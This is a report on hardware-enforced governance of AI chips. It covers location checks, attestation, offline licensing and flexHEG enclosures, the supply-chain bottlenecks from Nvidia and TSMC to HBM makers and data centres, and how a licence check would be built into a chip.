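# Coordinating the AI Chip Supply Chain for Hardware-Enforced Governance

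## What hardware-enforced governance is, and who makes an AI chip

Hardware-enforced governance means checking or enforcing rules on computing through features built into chips, their firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) or the enclosures around them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that a security component inside the iPhone already blocks unauthorised applications, and that Google uses a similar one to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The proposals for AI apply the same techniques to AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A phone's security protects its owner from other people, but a governance feature holds the owner to somebody else's rule, so its designers have to treat the owner as a possible attacker.

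Chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and leave little trace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws on earlier work to describe computing hardware as "detectable", "excludable" and "quantifiable": large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the number of operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do. Rules on chips could also be narrow, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

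### From design to data centre

Most of the governance papers analyse the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022 and has since replaced with faster models. Its supply chain is typical of AI chips. Nvidia, the designer, designs the circuits and writes the firmware but owns no chip factory. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. It prints the processors onto silicon wafers with machines from toolmakers such as the Dutch firm ASML. A memory maker such as South Korea's SK Hynix supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The packager, which for the H100 is also TSMC, joins processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. A server maker such as Foxconn or Supermicro then mounts the units, typically eight to a machine, together with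 ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. The last company in the chain is the data-centre operator, which controls the building, the power and the network connection. It may be a large cloud company, an AI developer or a "neocloud" (a firm such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips).

Some firms fill more than one of these roles. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs many of them in its own data centres. At several stages, only a handful of firms compete, and most are in the United States or allied countries.

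### The export rules behind the first proposals

The features were first meant to support US export controls, which require sellers to get government permission before shipping certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep American hardware out of Chinese military and surveillance systems and slow the development of China's most capable AI. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended the permission requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips on. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the weak point is that neither the exporter nor the department can reliably tell who holds a chip after it has left. In one reported case a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre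 to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Moving chips to a place or user that the export terms forbid is called diversion. Exporters guard against it by checking buyers against a government blacklist, but a new shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days to set up, while an investigation can take years. Because officials cannot see where chips go, they apply the controls to whole countries, which also restricts harmless buyers. In December 2026 the US was allowing Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defence bill that would tighten China's access to chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, a proposal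 to require tracking of exported chips (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026).

### Five features, from weakest to strongest

Location verification is the most limited mechanism because it only reports roughly where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Using several servers narrows the location to a region. An exporter can then learn that a chip sold to a Malaysian buyer is still near Malaysia, or that it has stopped answering. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the owner slows the replies to make the measurement less precise, the regulator can assume the worst about the chip's location. A rule that switches the chip off when it fails the check would add enforcement.

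Ansari rates the software version as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no basic research. He cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia has built part of it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). But the tool is a service for customers, and Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

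Remote attestation reveals more. The chip measures its own state, such as the exact firmware it has loaded, and signs the result with a key held in its root of trust, the small protected part of the chip that stores secret keys and checks firmware. A remote verifier with the matching public key can then confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. In principle, a developer could use such statements to show a regulator how much computation went into a model without handing over the model. This could have helped developers comply with Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order, since revoked, that required them to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

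The H100 already supports attestation. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture and offers the function as part of "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data from the company that hosts the machine. But attesting to what a training run did is much harder than attesting to firmware, and it would have to work across a whole cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari therefore places attestation good enough for governance in the research stage. Attestation also cannot stop anyone by itself. An owner with something to hide can decline to attest, and some other rule would then have to be enforced.

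Offline licensing provides the enforcement by letting a chip work fully only while it holds a valid licence, which here means a small signed file, not a legal permit. O'Gara and colleagues divide the design into a licence that states an amount of work, a meter that counts the work done (clock cycles are one candidate), and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Three features prevent cheating with the licence files. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that the owner cannot change, so a forged licence fails the signature check. Each licence names one device, so it will not work on another. Licence numbers only increase, so an old licence cannot be reused. The regulator can disable a smuggled chip without finding it, by no longer issuing licences for it.

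The closest commercial equivalent is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions of Intel processors. No regulator runs such a scheme for AI chips. In 2024, CNAS thought a firmware update could add an early version to chips already planned for export. However, commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip, and an owner who can alter the usage meter can keep using the chip without forging a licence.

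Limits on linking chips together are more selective than a licence for the whole chip. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, while smaller jobs can still run on chips with fast connections to only a few others. One version, the "fixed set", groups chips into a pod at the start and throttles all traffic beyond it. An idea that arose from a US government request for comment would have allowed less than one gigabyte per second outside the pod. The other version gives every chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many other chips it can connect to, which an authorised body can raise or lower.

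Neither exists, and Ansari rates restrictions at the level of the chip as speculative. An owner must tamper with every chip to evade licensing, but O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could get around these restrictions by carrying the averaged training updates between pods. Ansari also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, but each improvement in such methods makes a limit on bandwidth less effective, while location checks and licences are largely unaffected.

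The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor", and everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through that processor. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor is programmable, so its rules can change without new hardware. It could block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. Depending on the configuration, the owner alone or a group of states might be able to change the rules.

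A flexHEG could do everything the features above do, and more. It could halt a training run that skips a required safety test, or allow a model to run only on approved machines. It could not detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching software for vulnerabilities, which involves the same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. Its proposers are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect high physical security to take several years and early versions to be less secure.

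### Where the proposals came from

The literature on these features is young. In January 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues published *Secure, Governable Chips* at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" and argued that AI chips already had many of the necessary parts but lacked protection against a determined owner. In the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, worked out offline licensing and the fixed set. Under their licensing scheme, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out.

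The flexHEG followed that summer, from a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements: it must be impossible to bypass the check and still have a working device, and the rules must be as easy to change as possible without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) then developed the idea more fully for the first time in *Interim Report*, with international agreements in mind. In December 2024, CNAS returned to the nearer-term goal of catching smugglers. It judged country-level location checks ready to implement immediately but wanted more research before anyone relied on the rest.

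Papers published in 2025 were more cautious about the engineering, though they proposed more ambitious uses. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, and much of their paper consists of open questions. Petrie and colleagues loosened the original flexHEG definition, partly because it had proved hard to meet, and outlined how companies could first buy the security for their own reasons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it was uncertain whether they would. CNAS had estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware features. Ansari, citing the same work, adds four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. On these estimates, if the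 firms had started in January 2024, the features would have been widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

### Why no single participant can do it

All these estimates assume that the firms want to do the work. Nvidia could put a licence check into every chip it sells, but it could not make AMD or Google do the same, and customers who disliked the check might buy from a firm that left it out. A government can require the check from every seller under its law, but the firms would have to build it because they have the designs, the firmware and the engineers who understand them.

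It may not even know what is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked, so the only source is the recollection of a politician with a stake in the act, though it agrees with Ansari's independent rating of location checks. The dispute also matters legally, because the act's March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

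Even if chip designers agree to add a governance feature, an operator may keep its machines off the public internet for good security reasons, and then a location server cannot measure their location. A foundry may also make chips without the feature for another customer. The stock of chips sold without any such feature grows each month, which is why O'Gara and colleagues put so much value on methods that firms can retrofit.

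CNAS was hopeful because a small number of allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those few would need to agree. It named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the ones for Washington to approach. The argument is good for leading-edge chips, but it weakens as other countries learn to make chips that are good enough. Petrie and colleagues concede that even under a worldwide flexHEG agreement, any state with its own chip factories could go back to producing chips without the device.

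## Where the supply chain is narrow

CNAS hopes that a few allied countries could get governance features into every leading AI chip. This depends on bottlenecks, which are stages of production with few suppliers and no quick substitute. Both conditions matter, because even a seller with 90% of a market has little leverage over a customer who can switch within weeks. Three equal sellers can still form a bottleneck if all of them have already sold next year's output.

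Firms at different points in the supply chain have different powers. A designer can add a feature to the chip. A foundry, memory maker or toolmaker can withhold something needed to make the chip. A server maker or cloud company can observe the finished chip in use. Hardware-enforced governance needs all three powers, because someone has to build the location or licence check, someone has to keep chips without it off the market, and someone has to know who holds the chips. CNAS's plan depended on ownership records and, where necessary, inspections for tampering.

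*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in a similar way, although it sorts policies rather than firms, which are sorted in the table below. It argues that governments should be able to halt very large training runs worldwide, and that this requires three kinds of tools: changes to hardware, tracing of chips and components, and legal limits on production and trade.

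| Stage | Add a feature to the chip | Refuse supply | Observe the chip in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Yes, in circuits and firmware | Yes, unless the buyer can use a rival's chip | Only if the chip reports back |
| Design software | No, though a vendor can offer a ready-made security block | Yes, but only new designs stop | No |
| Lithography machines | No | Yes, but installed machines keep running | No |
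| Leading-edge manufacturing | No, the foundry builds its customer's design | Yes, with effect after about four months | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | No | Yes, with effect after about two months | No |
| Advanced packaging | Partly, for example an enclosure | Yes, with effect after about two months | No |
| Server assembly | Partly, on the circuit board or case | Weakly, because rivals can take the order | Only during testing and delivery |
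| Data-centre operation | No | Only to its own tenants | Yes |

The delays come from a production model by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In the model, a foundry makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping, and the designer must have the memory by then. Stockpiling would lengthen these times, since Nvidia and AMD hold parts and finished chips in anticipation of orders.

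### Chip design

Nvidia, an American company, held roughly 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). In November 2026 it reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. Its market share makes it the only firm in the chain that could by itself put a feature into most of the world's new AI chips.

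Chip design is becoming less concentrated because Nvidia's largest customers now design their own chips. Google has the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are investing in similar projects. A forecast reported by Tom's Hardware put servers with such custom chips at 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. It projected that custom-chip shipments would grow by 44.6% that year, compared with 16.1% for general-purpose GPUs such as Nvidia's. Those growth rates imply a custom share of about 24% in 2025, so the shift is gradual.

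Google relies on its own chips much more than the other big American cloud companies do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 Google held computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs supplied almost 4 million of that, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other companies had bought most of their computing power from Nvidia, and Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. All these numbers are estimates from revenue, prices and press reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom, and the Amazon figures are the least certain.

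Google designs the TPU in-house, so it can both add a feature to the chip and observe the chip in use. But an export rule that applies when a chip is sold does not cover a chip that its designer keeps. That gap is narrowing, since Epoch AI expected Google to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. In-house design also involves more companies. Broadcom works with Google on the TPU, and Epoch AI lists Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's partners for Trainium. A regulator that wanted the same feature in all these chips would need to deal with several engineering teams.

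Just five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, and all but Huawei are American. A single US law could cover those four, but not the Chinese designers, who took nearly 41% of their home market in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

Some customers could replace Nvidia faster than others. One that already runs two kinds of chip can shift its next order to the other supplier. A company that starts from nothing usually needs two or three years to design an accelerator, and then has to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. The possibility of switching matters to Nvidia because hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, supplied $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre revenue in the quarter reported in November 2026.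 Several of them design competing chips.

Customers who leave Nvidia for a rival still have to wait for chips that depend on the same factories and memory. Nvidia's supply commitments, which are purchases it has promised to make from suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. With so much capacity already committed, a rival that left out a governance feature could not quickly make enough chips for everyone who disliked the feature. While the shortage lasts, it therefore protects a designer that adds one from losing those customers.

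### Design software and lithography machines

Chip designers use specialised software to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a chip. Three firms supply most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German parent and large American operations. Each foundry certifies their tools for its own manufacturing process, so a new vendor needs a foundry's cooperation as well as good software. Chinese vendors can replace some of these tools for older processes, but replacing all of them at the leading edge would probably take many years. The market became slightly more concentrated when Synopsys bought the simulation company Ansys in July 2025.

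In May 2025 the US government restricted sales at this stage by requiring the three firms to get permission before selling to China. It lifted the requirement in early July. The episode shows that an order can take effect quickly when the vendors are few and mostly under one legal system. The effect on chips would have taken much longer to appear, because a foundry can keep making a finished design for years. Software vendors also license ready-made circuit blocks, including security blocks, so they could make a governance feature cheaper to adopt, though the designer would still decide whether to include it.

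Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Nikon and Canon of Japan make machines for coarser layers. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the machines in volume production about 13 years later, around 2019, which gives some idea of how long a substitute would take.

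If ASML refused to supply its customers, the effect would be powerful but slow. Their existing machines would keep working, though less reliably without parts and service, and only the expansion of output would stop at once. Stopping expansion matters more in a shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines, because they cannot get enough memory.

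ASML knows where its machines are, though it cannot put a rule into an AI chip or see how anyone uses one. The number of machines in a factory limits how many advanced chips the factory can produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues include tracking critical equipment among their tracing tools. A regulator could use such records to notice a factory whose output did not match its declared sales.

### Leading-edge manufacturing

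TSMC of Taiwan earned 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC of China 5.4%. These shares cover every kind of contract chip manufacturing, including old processes for power controllers and display drivers. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the advanced processes that AI chips need.

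Concentration in the foundry market is rising. TSMC's second-quarter share was 62% in 2024 (The Asia Business Daily, *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*) and 70.2% in 2025 (Evertiq, *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%*, 2025). Samsung's share fell from 11.5% to 7.3% and then to 5.9%. In a separate series from Counterpoint Research, TSMC's share rose from 69% in the last quarter of 2024 to 73% in the first quarter of 2026.

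In-house chips weaken Nvidia's position in design, but they have strengthened TSMC because it makes nearly all of them. TSMC also manufactures Nvidia's chips. *AI-Driven Foundry Boom*, published by Design & Reuse in December 2026, argues more generally that foundries become more valuable as more companies design chips without manufacturing them.

Until recently, AI designers were a small part of TSMC's advanced business. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. Phones and computers used most of the rest, and an AI designer who wanted more could outbid a phone maker. AI designers now have less capacity left to bid away from other buyers. ksinq (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI customers would take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The two estimates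 are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI counts four designers across several process generations and SemiAnalysis counts all AI customers on one. Still, customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nanometres by the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

New capacity outside Taiwan is the main counter-trend. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes a challenge to TSMC's lead, with Intel and Samsung both selling 2-nanometre products in the first quarter of 2026, before the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip appeared. These were the firms' own laptop and phone processors, which are much smaller than AI accelerators and easier to make in quantity. An AI chip designer that switched from TSMC would have to rework its design for the other company's process, which typically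 takes more than a year, and then wait for enough good chips per wafer. TSMC's revenue does not yet show a slowdown from this competition.

TSMC's foreign factories spread the risk of war or earthquake, but the same company still makes the decisions. Building them is slow even for the industry leader. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Chips made in Arizona have gone to Taiwan for packaging, according to Live in the Future's *TSMC Makes 3.65 Million AI Chip Modules a Year*. A factory in Arizona puts more of the work within reach of American inspectors, but the United States does not yet have a complete supply chain for AI chips.

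TSMC has the strongest power to block a chip by refusing to make it, but almost no other power over it. It manufactures chips from the designer's data, but it does not write the firmware or see the chips after delivery. However, it knows how many wafers each customer ordered, which would help a regulator check a designer's sales records.

### High-bandwidth memory

Only three companies make HBM in volume: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). SK Hynix held 64% a year earlier.

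Concentration is therefore falling, though no fourth supplier has entered. Samsung gained mainly through the newest generation, HBM4. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* that SK Hynix had trouble matching the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. 권 also cites an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in that quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based its estimate on regional export statistics. Its growth rates imply that the two companies were already almost level in the second quarter, which does not fit Counterpoint's 17-point gap, so the exact shares are less clear than the direction of change.

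Memory also has no quick substitute. Each new generation has to pass tests with the customer's processor, and even SK Hynix, the market leader, fell months behind. A buyer that had approved all three suppliers could in principle switch among them, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three had effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. New production lines take years to build and equip.

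The shortage has shifted bargaining power towards the memory makers. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026 and had long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026). When its HBM4 ran late, SK Hynix switched some of the capacity to ordinary memory, which was also scarce.

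Samsung and SK Hynix earn most of their DRAM revenue from memory other than HBM. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*, puts third-quarter 2026 revenue from all DRAM, including HBM, at $72.8 billion for Samsung and $55.3 billion for SK Hynix. Based on Bernstein's estimates of HBM revenue, HBM was only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14% of SK Hynix's. A memory maker that turned away an AI chip designer would lose a modest part of its sales and could probably sell much of the capacity to someone else, but the designer could not ship its chips.

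This power has limits. Price ceilings in long-term agreements covered about half of all DRAM purchases in late 2026, and a supplier that has signed for several years cannot easily add a condition halfway through. Buyers who expect a refusal also stock up. Epoch AI notes that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, around the time that new US export controls closed the market.

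A memory maker could refuse to supply any designer whose chips lacked a governance feature, but it could not build the feature itself, because the licence check, usage meter and signing keys belong in or beside the processor. Memory stacks also don't report where they end up.

### Advanced packaging

TSMC also leads in packaging, with a method called CoWoS that uses a thin, very densely wired silicon layer. It does not publish its capacity, but Epoch AI uses estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited the supply of AI chips more than anything else, and the four largest American designers took nearly all of the output.

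Packaging is the easiest of the scarce stages to expand. Its capacity more than doubled in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025, while a leading-edge factory takes four years or more to build. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States have also expanded, so TSMC's dominance is probably weakening slightly. The chip designer must still approve any new supplier. In *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, techsoda argues that this approval, and no longer capacity, is the constraint in the first half of 2026. Live in the Future disagrees and estimates that TSMC's 2026 packaging output is 20% to 27% below demand. Epoch AI and ksinq describe the pressure on capacity easing during 2025, which favours techsoda's account, but a large rise in orders could reverse that easing.

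A packaging firm can refuse to package a chip, and it could also add a tamper-proof enclosure or a separate security chip if the designer had planned for one. It tests and counts finished units, so its records are better evidence of how many AI chips exist than a foundry's wafer count. But TSMC is both the largest packager and the largest foundry. Its refusal would stop both steps, and a regulator that checked TSMC's wafer records against its packaging records would be relying on the company to confirm its own figures.

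### Server assembly and the data centre

Server assembly is the least concentrated stage. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan and Supermicro and Dell of the United States all build AI servers, and other firms can do the work. If one assembler refused an order, a large buyer could usually place it with another within months. The newest products may be making this stage more concentrated, because few assemblers can test and cool large numbers of racks like Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 processors.

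An assembler records serial numbers, tests each machine and knows the delivery address. These records are useful evidence against a buyer whose order does not fit its business. After delivery, only the data-centre operator has physical access to the machine, and this part of the supply chain is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many AI developers own little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get almost all their computing power from these companies and other cloud providers such as CoreWeave.

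Five American companies could therefore observe most of the world's AI chips without new hardware, using their building records, network controls and customer accounts. But the chips in their data centres are the least likely to be diverted, and Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips altogether. Location checks are most useful for the other 29%, where ownership is more scattered.

### What a concentration index does not measure

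Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

For foundries in the second quarter of 2026, the ten largest firms in TrendForce's ranking give:

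72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² + 2.3² + (4 × 0.8²) ≈ 5,354

TSMC contributes 5,256 of that. The many small firms outside the top ten could add at most about 3 points. For HBM in the same quarter, Counterpoint's shares give:

50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated for HBM is slightly too high because the rounded market shares add up to 101%. In the first quarter, with shares of 58%, 21% and 21%, the index was 4,246. HBM was becoming less concentrated, while the foundry market was becoming more so, with TSMC's contribution to the foundry index rising from 3,844 in the second quarter of 2024 to 4,928 a year later.

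The foundry and HBM markets are both far above the threshold, and the foundry market looks much more concentrated. But the index doesn't show whether TSMC has more leverage over a chip designer than SK Hynix does, because it measures only sellers' market shares, not spare capacity. If SK Hynix stopped deliveries, the world would lose half its HBM supply, and the company's two rivals couldn't replace it because their output is already sold. A firm with a larger share of another market may have less leverage if its competitors have idle factories.

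The index also leaves out the buyers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together bought over 90% of the world's HBM, by value, and over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC could cripple Nvidia by refusing to supply it, but much of TSMC's own packaging capacity would sit idle while the refusal lasted. Because both sides would lose so much, neither is likely to threaten to cut off the other over a governance feature unless a government requires it.

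If a government is to require hardware-enforced governance, the firms' home countries matter as well as their number. When firms from the same country count as one, the concentration index for foundries rises to about 6,200, because Taiwan's four companies in the top ten have 78% of revenue. The index for HBM rises to about 7,200, because South Korean suppliers have 83% of the market. HBM is therefore more concentrated than foundry by country, although it is less concentrated by firm. A South Korean rule would cover more of the HBM market than a Taiwanese rule would cover of the foundry market, although Taiwan's share of advanced manufacturing alone is higher still. The calculation is rough because Micron and TSMC both have factories abroad and the United States also claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology.

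Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects to treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. It argues that smuggling is growing, that better algorithms get more out of each chip, and that wide use of AI now matters as much as training the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that released a highly competitive model for far less than its American rivals charged. But it accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and its own proposal keeps limits on computing as one layer among several, so its objection is stronger against relying on chips alone than against using them.

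The leverage from shortages is also temporary. A designer that began work on hardened features in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031, based on CNAS's estimate of development time, but Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last only through 2027. Memory makers might again be competing for orders by the time the chips were ready, which would weaken any threat to withhold HBM from designers who left the features out.

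## How a governance feature gets into a working chip

How soon a designer could supply a governance feature depends on how much of it needs new silicon. A signed licence check is a useful example because nearly every firm in the chain handles some part of it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a version with thousands of small "security blocks" inside each AI chip. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and tops up a stored allowance, which falls by one with each operation the block guards. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on.

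An old licence would work again only if a block happened to repeat an earlier number. The numbers are 128 bits long. Suppose that a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and that every block gets two licences a day for five years:

10⁴ × 10⁶ × 2 × 1,825 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹³ licences issued

3.7 × 10¹³ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵ chance that a new number matches an old one

The table follows the check from the rule on paper to the chip in use.

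| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule that the chip should enforce | Requirements for the engineers | Designer, perhaps under a regulator's orders |
| Circuit design | Requirements and ready-made circuit blocks | A layout of the whole chip | Designer |
| Tape-out | The finished layout | Masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern | Designer, then foundry |
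| Manufacture | Masks and blank wafers | Wafers of processors | Foundry |
| Testing | Wafers and a test programme | Working processors and test records | Foundry or test contractor |
| Key insertion | A random secret | A chip with its own identity and certificate | Designer, often at another firm's factory |
| Packaging | Processors and memory | A finished AI chip | Packager |
| Board and server assembly | AI chips, network cards and controllers | A server | Server maker |
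| Firmware signing | Firmware code | Firmware that the chip will accept | Designer |
| Online service | A request from the chip | A licence, or a verdict on the chip's condition | Designer, regulator or another issuer |

### From specification to silicon

The specification has to express a rule in units that a circuit can count. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, recommends units such as operations, tokens or running time, because a chip cannot attest to "abstract compute". Petrie's blocks count only the operations they guard. Counting all the arithmetic in a training run is harder. Ansari places it in the research stage, although he calls it the foundation of every rule with a computing threshold. If the designer picks a poor unit, the check can work as designed and still enforce the wrong limit. For example, a licence measured in clock cycles runs down as fast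 on an idle chip as on a busy one.

During circuit design, engineers would add the security blocks to the chip's code, as they do with other ready-made blocks, before software turns the code into a layout. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would then take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Choosing where to put the blocks is harder than finding space for them, because every route by which the chip computes or moves data should pass through several blocks. Otherwise, part of the chip will work without a licence. Petrie therefore recommends an audit of the physical layout.

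That audit has to come before tape-out, when the designer releases the layout to the foundry. Any later change to the circuit needs new masks and months more in the factory. Petrie would wire the issuer's public key into the circuit itself, so that nobody could install a wrong one afterwards. This makes tape-out a political deadline too, because the issuer would have to exist and have its keys by then. The issuer also could not replace the public key in chips already made. A designer could avoid the deadline by having the factory write the key into each finished chip, but then a mistake or a dishonest employee could put in the wrong one.

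A foundry prints whatever is on the masks, so it cannot leave the check out through neglect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that putting security circuits on the same piece of silicon as the processor also prevents anyone from diverting a batch of processors before the security part is added. Someone involved in design or manufacture could still alter the circuit on purpose. Petrie suggests catching this by taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips.

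### Testing and the device's secret

Testers probe each chip on the wafer and test it again after packaging. To test a licence check, they would have to confirm that the chip runs with a valid licence and stops without one. If they tested only that it runs, they would pass a chip whose check did nothing, and the customer would have no reason to report the fault. Chips also reach the testers in a manufacturing mode that gives engineers deep access, which someone has to disable before the chips ship.

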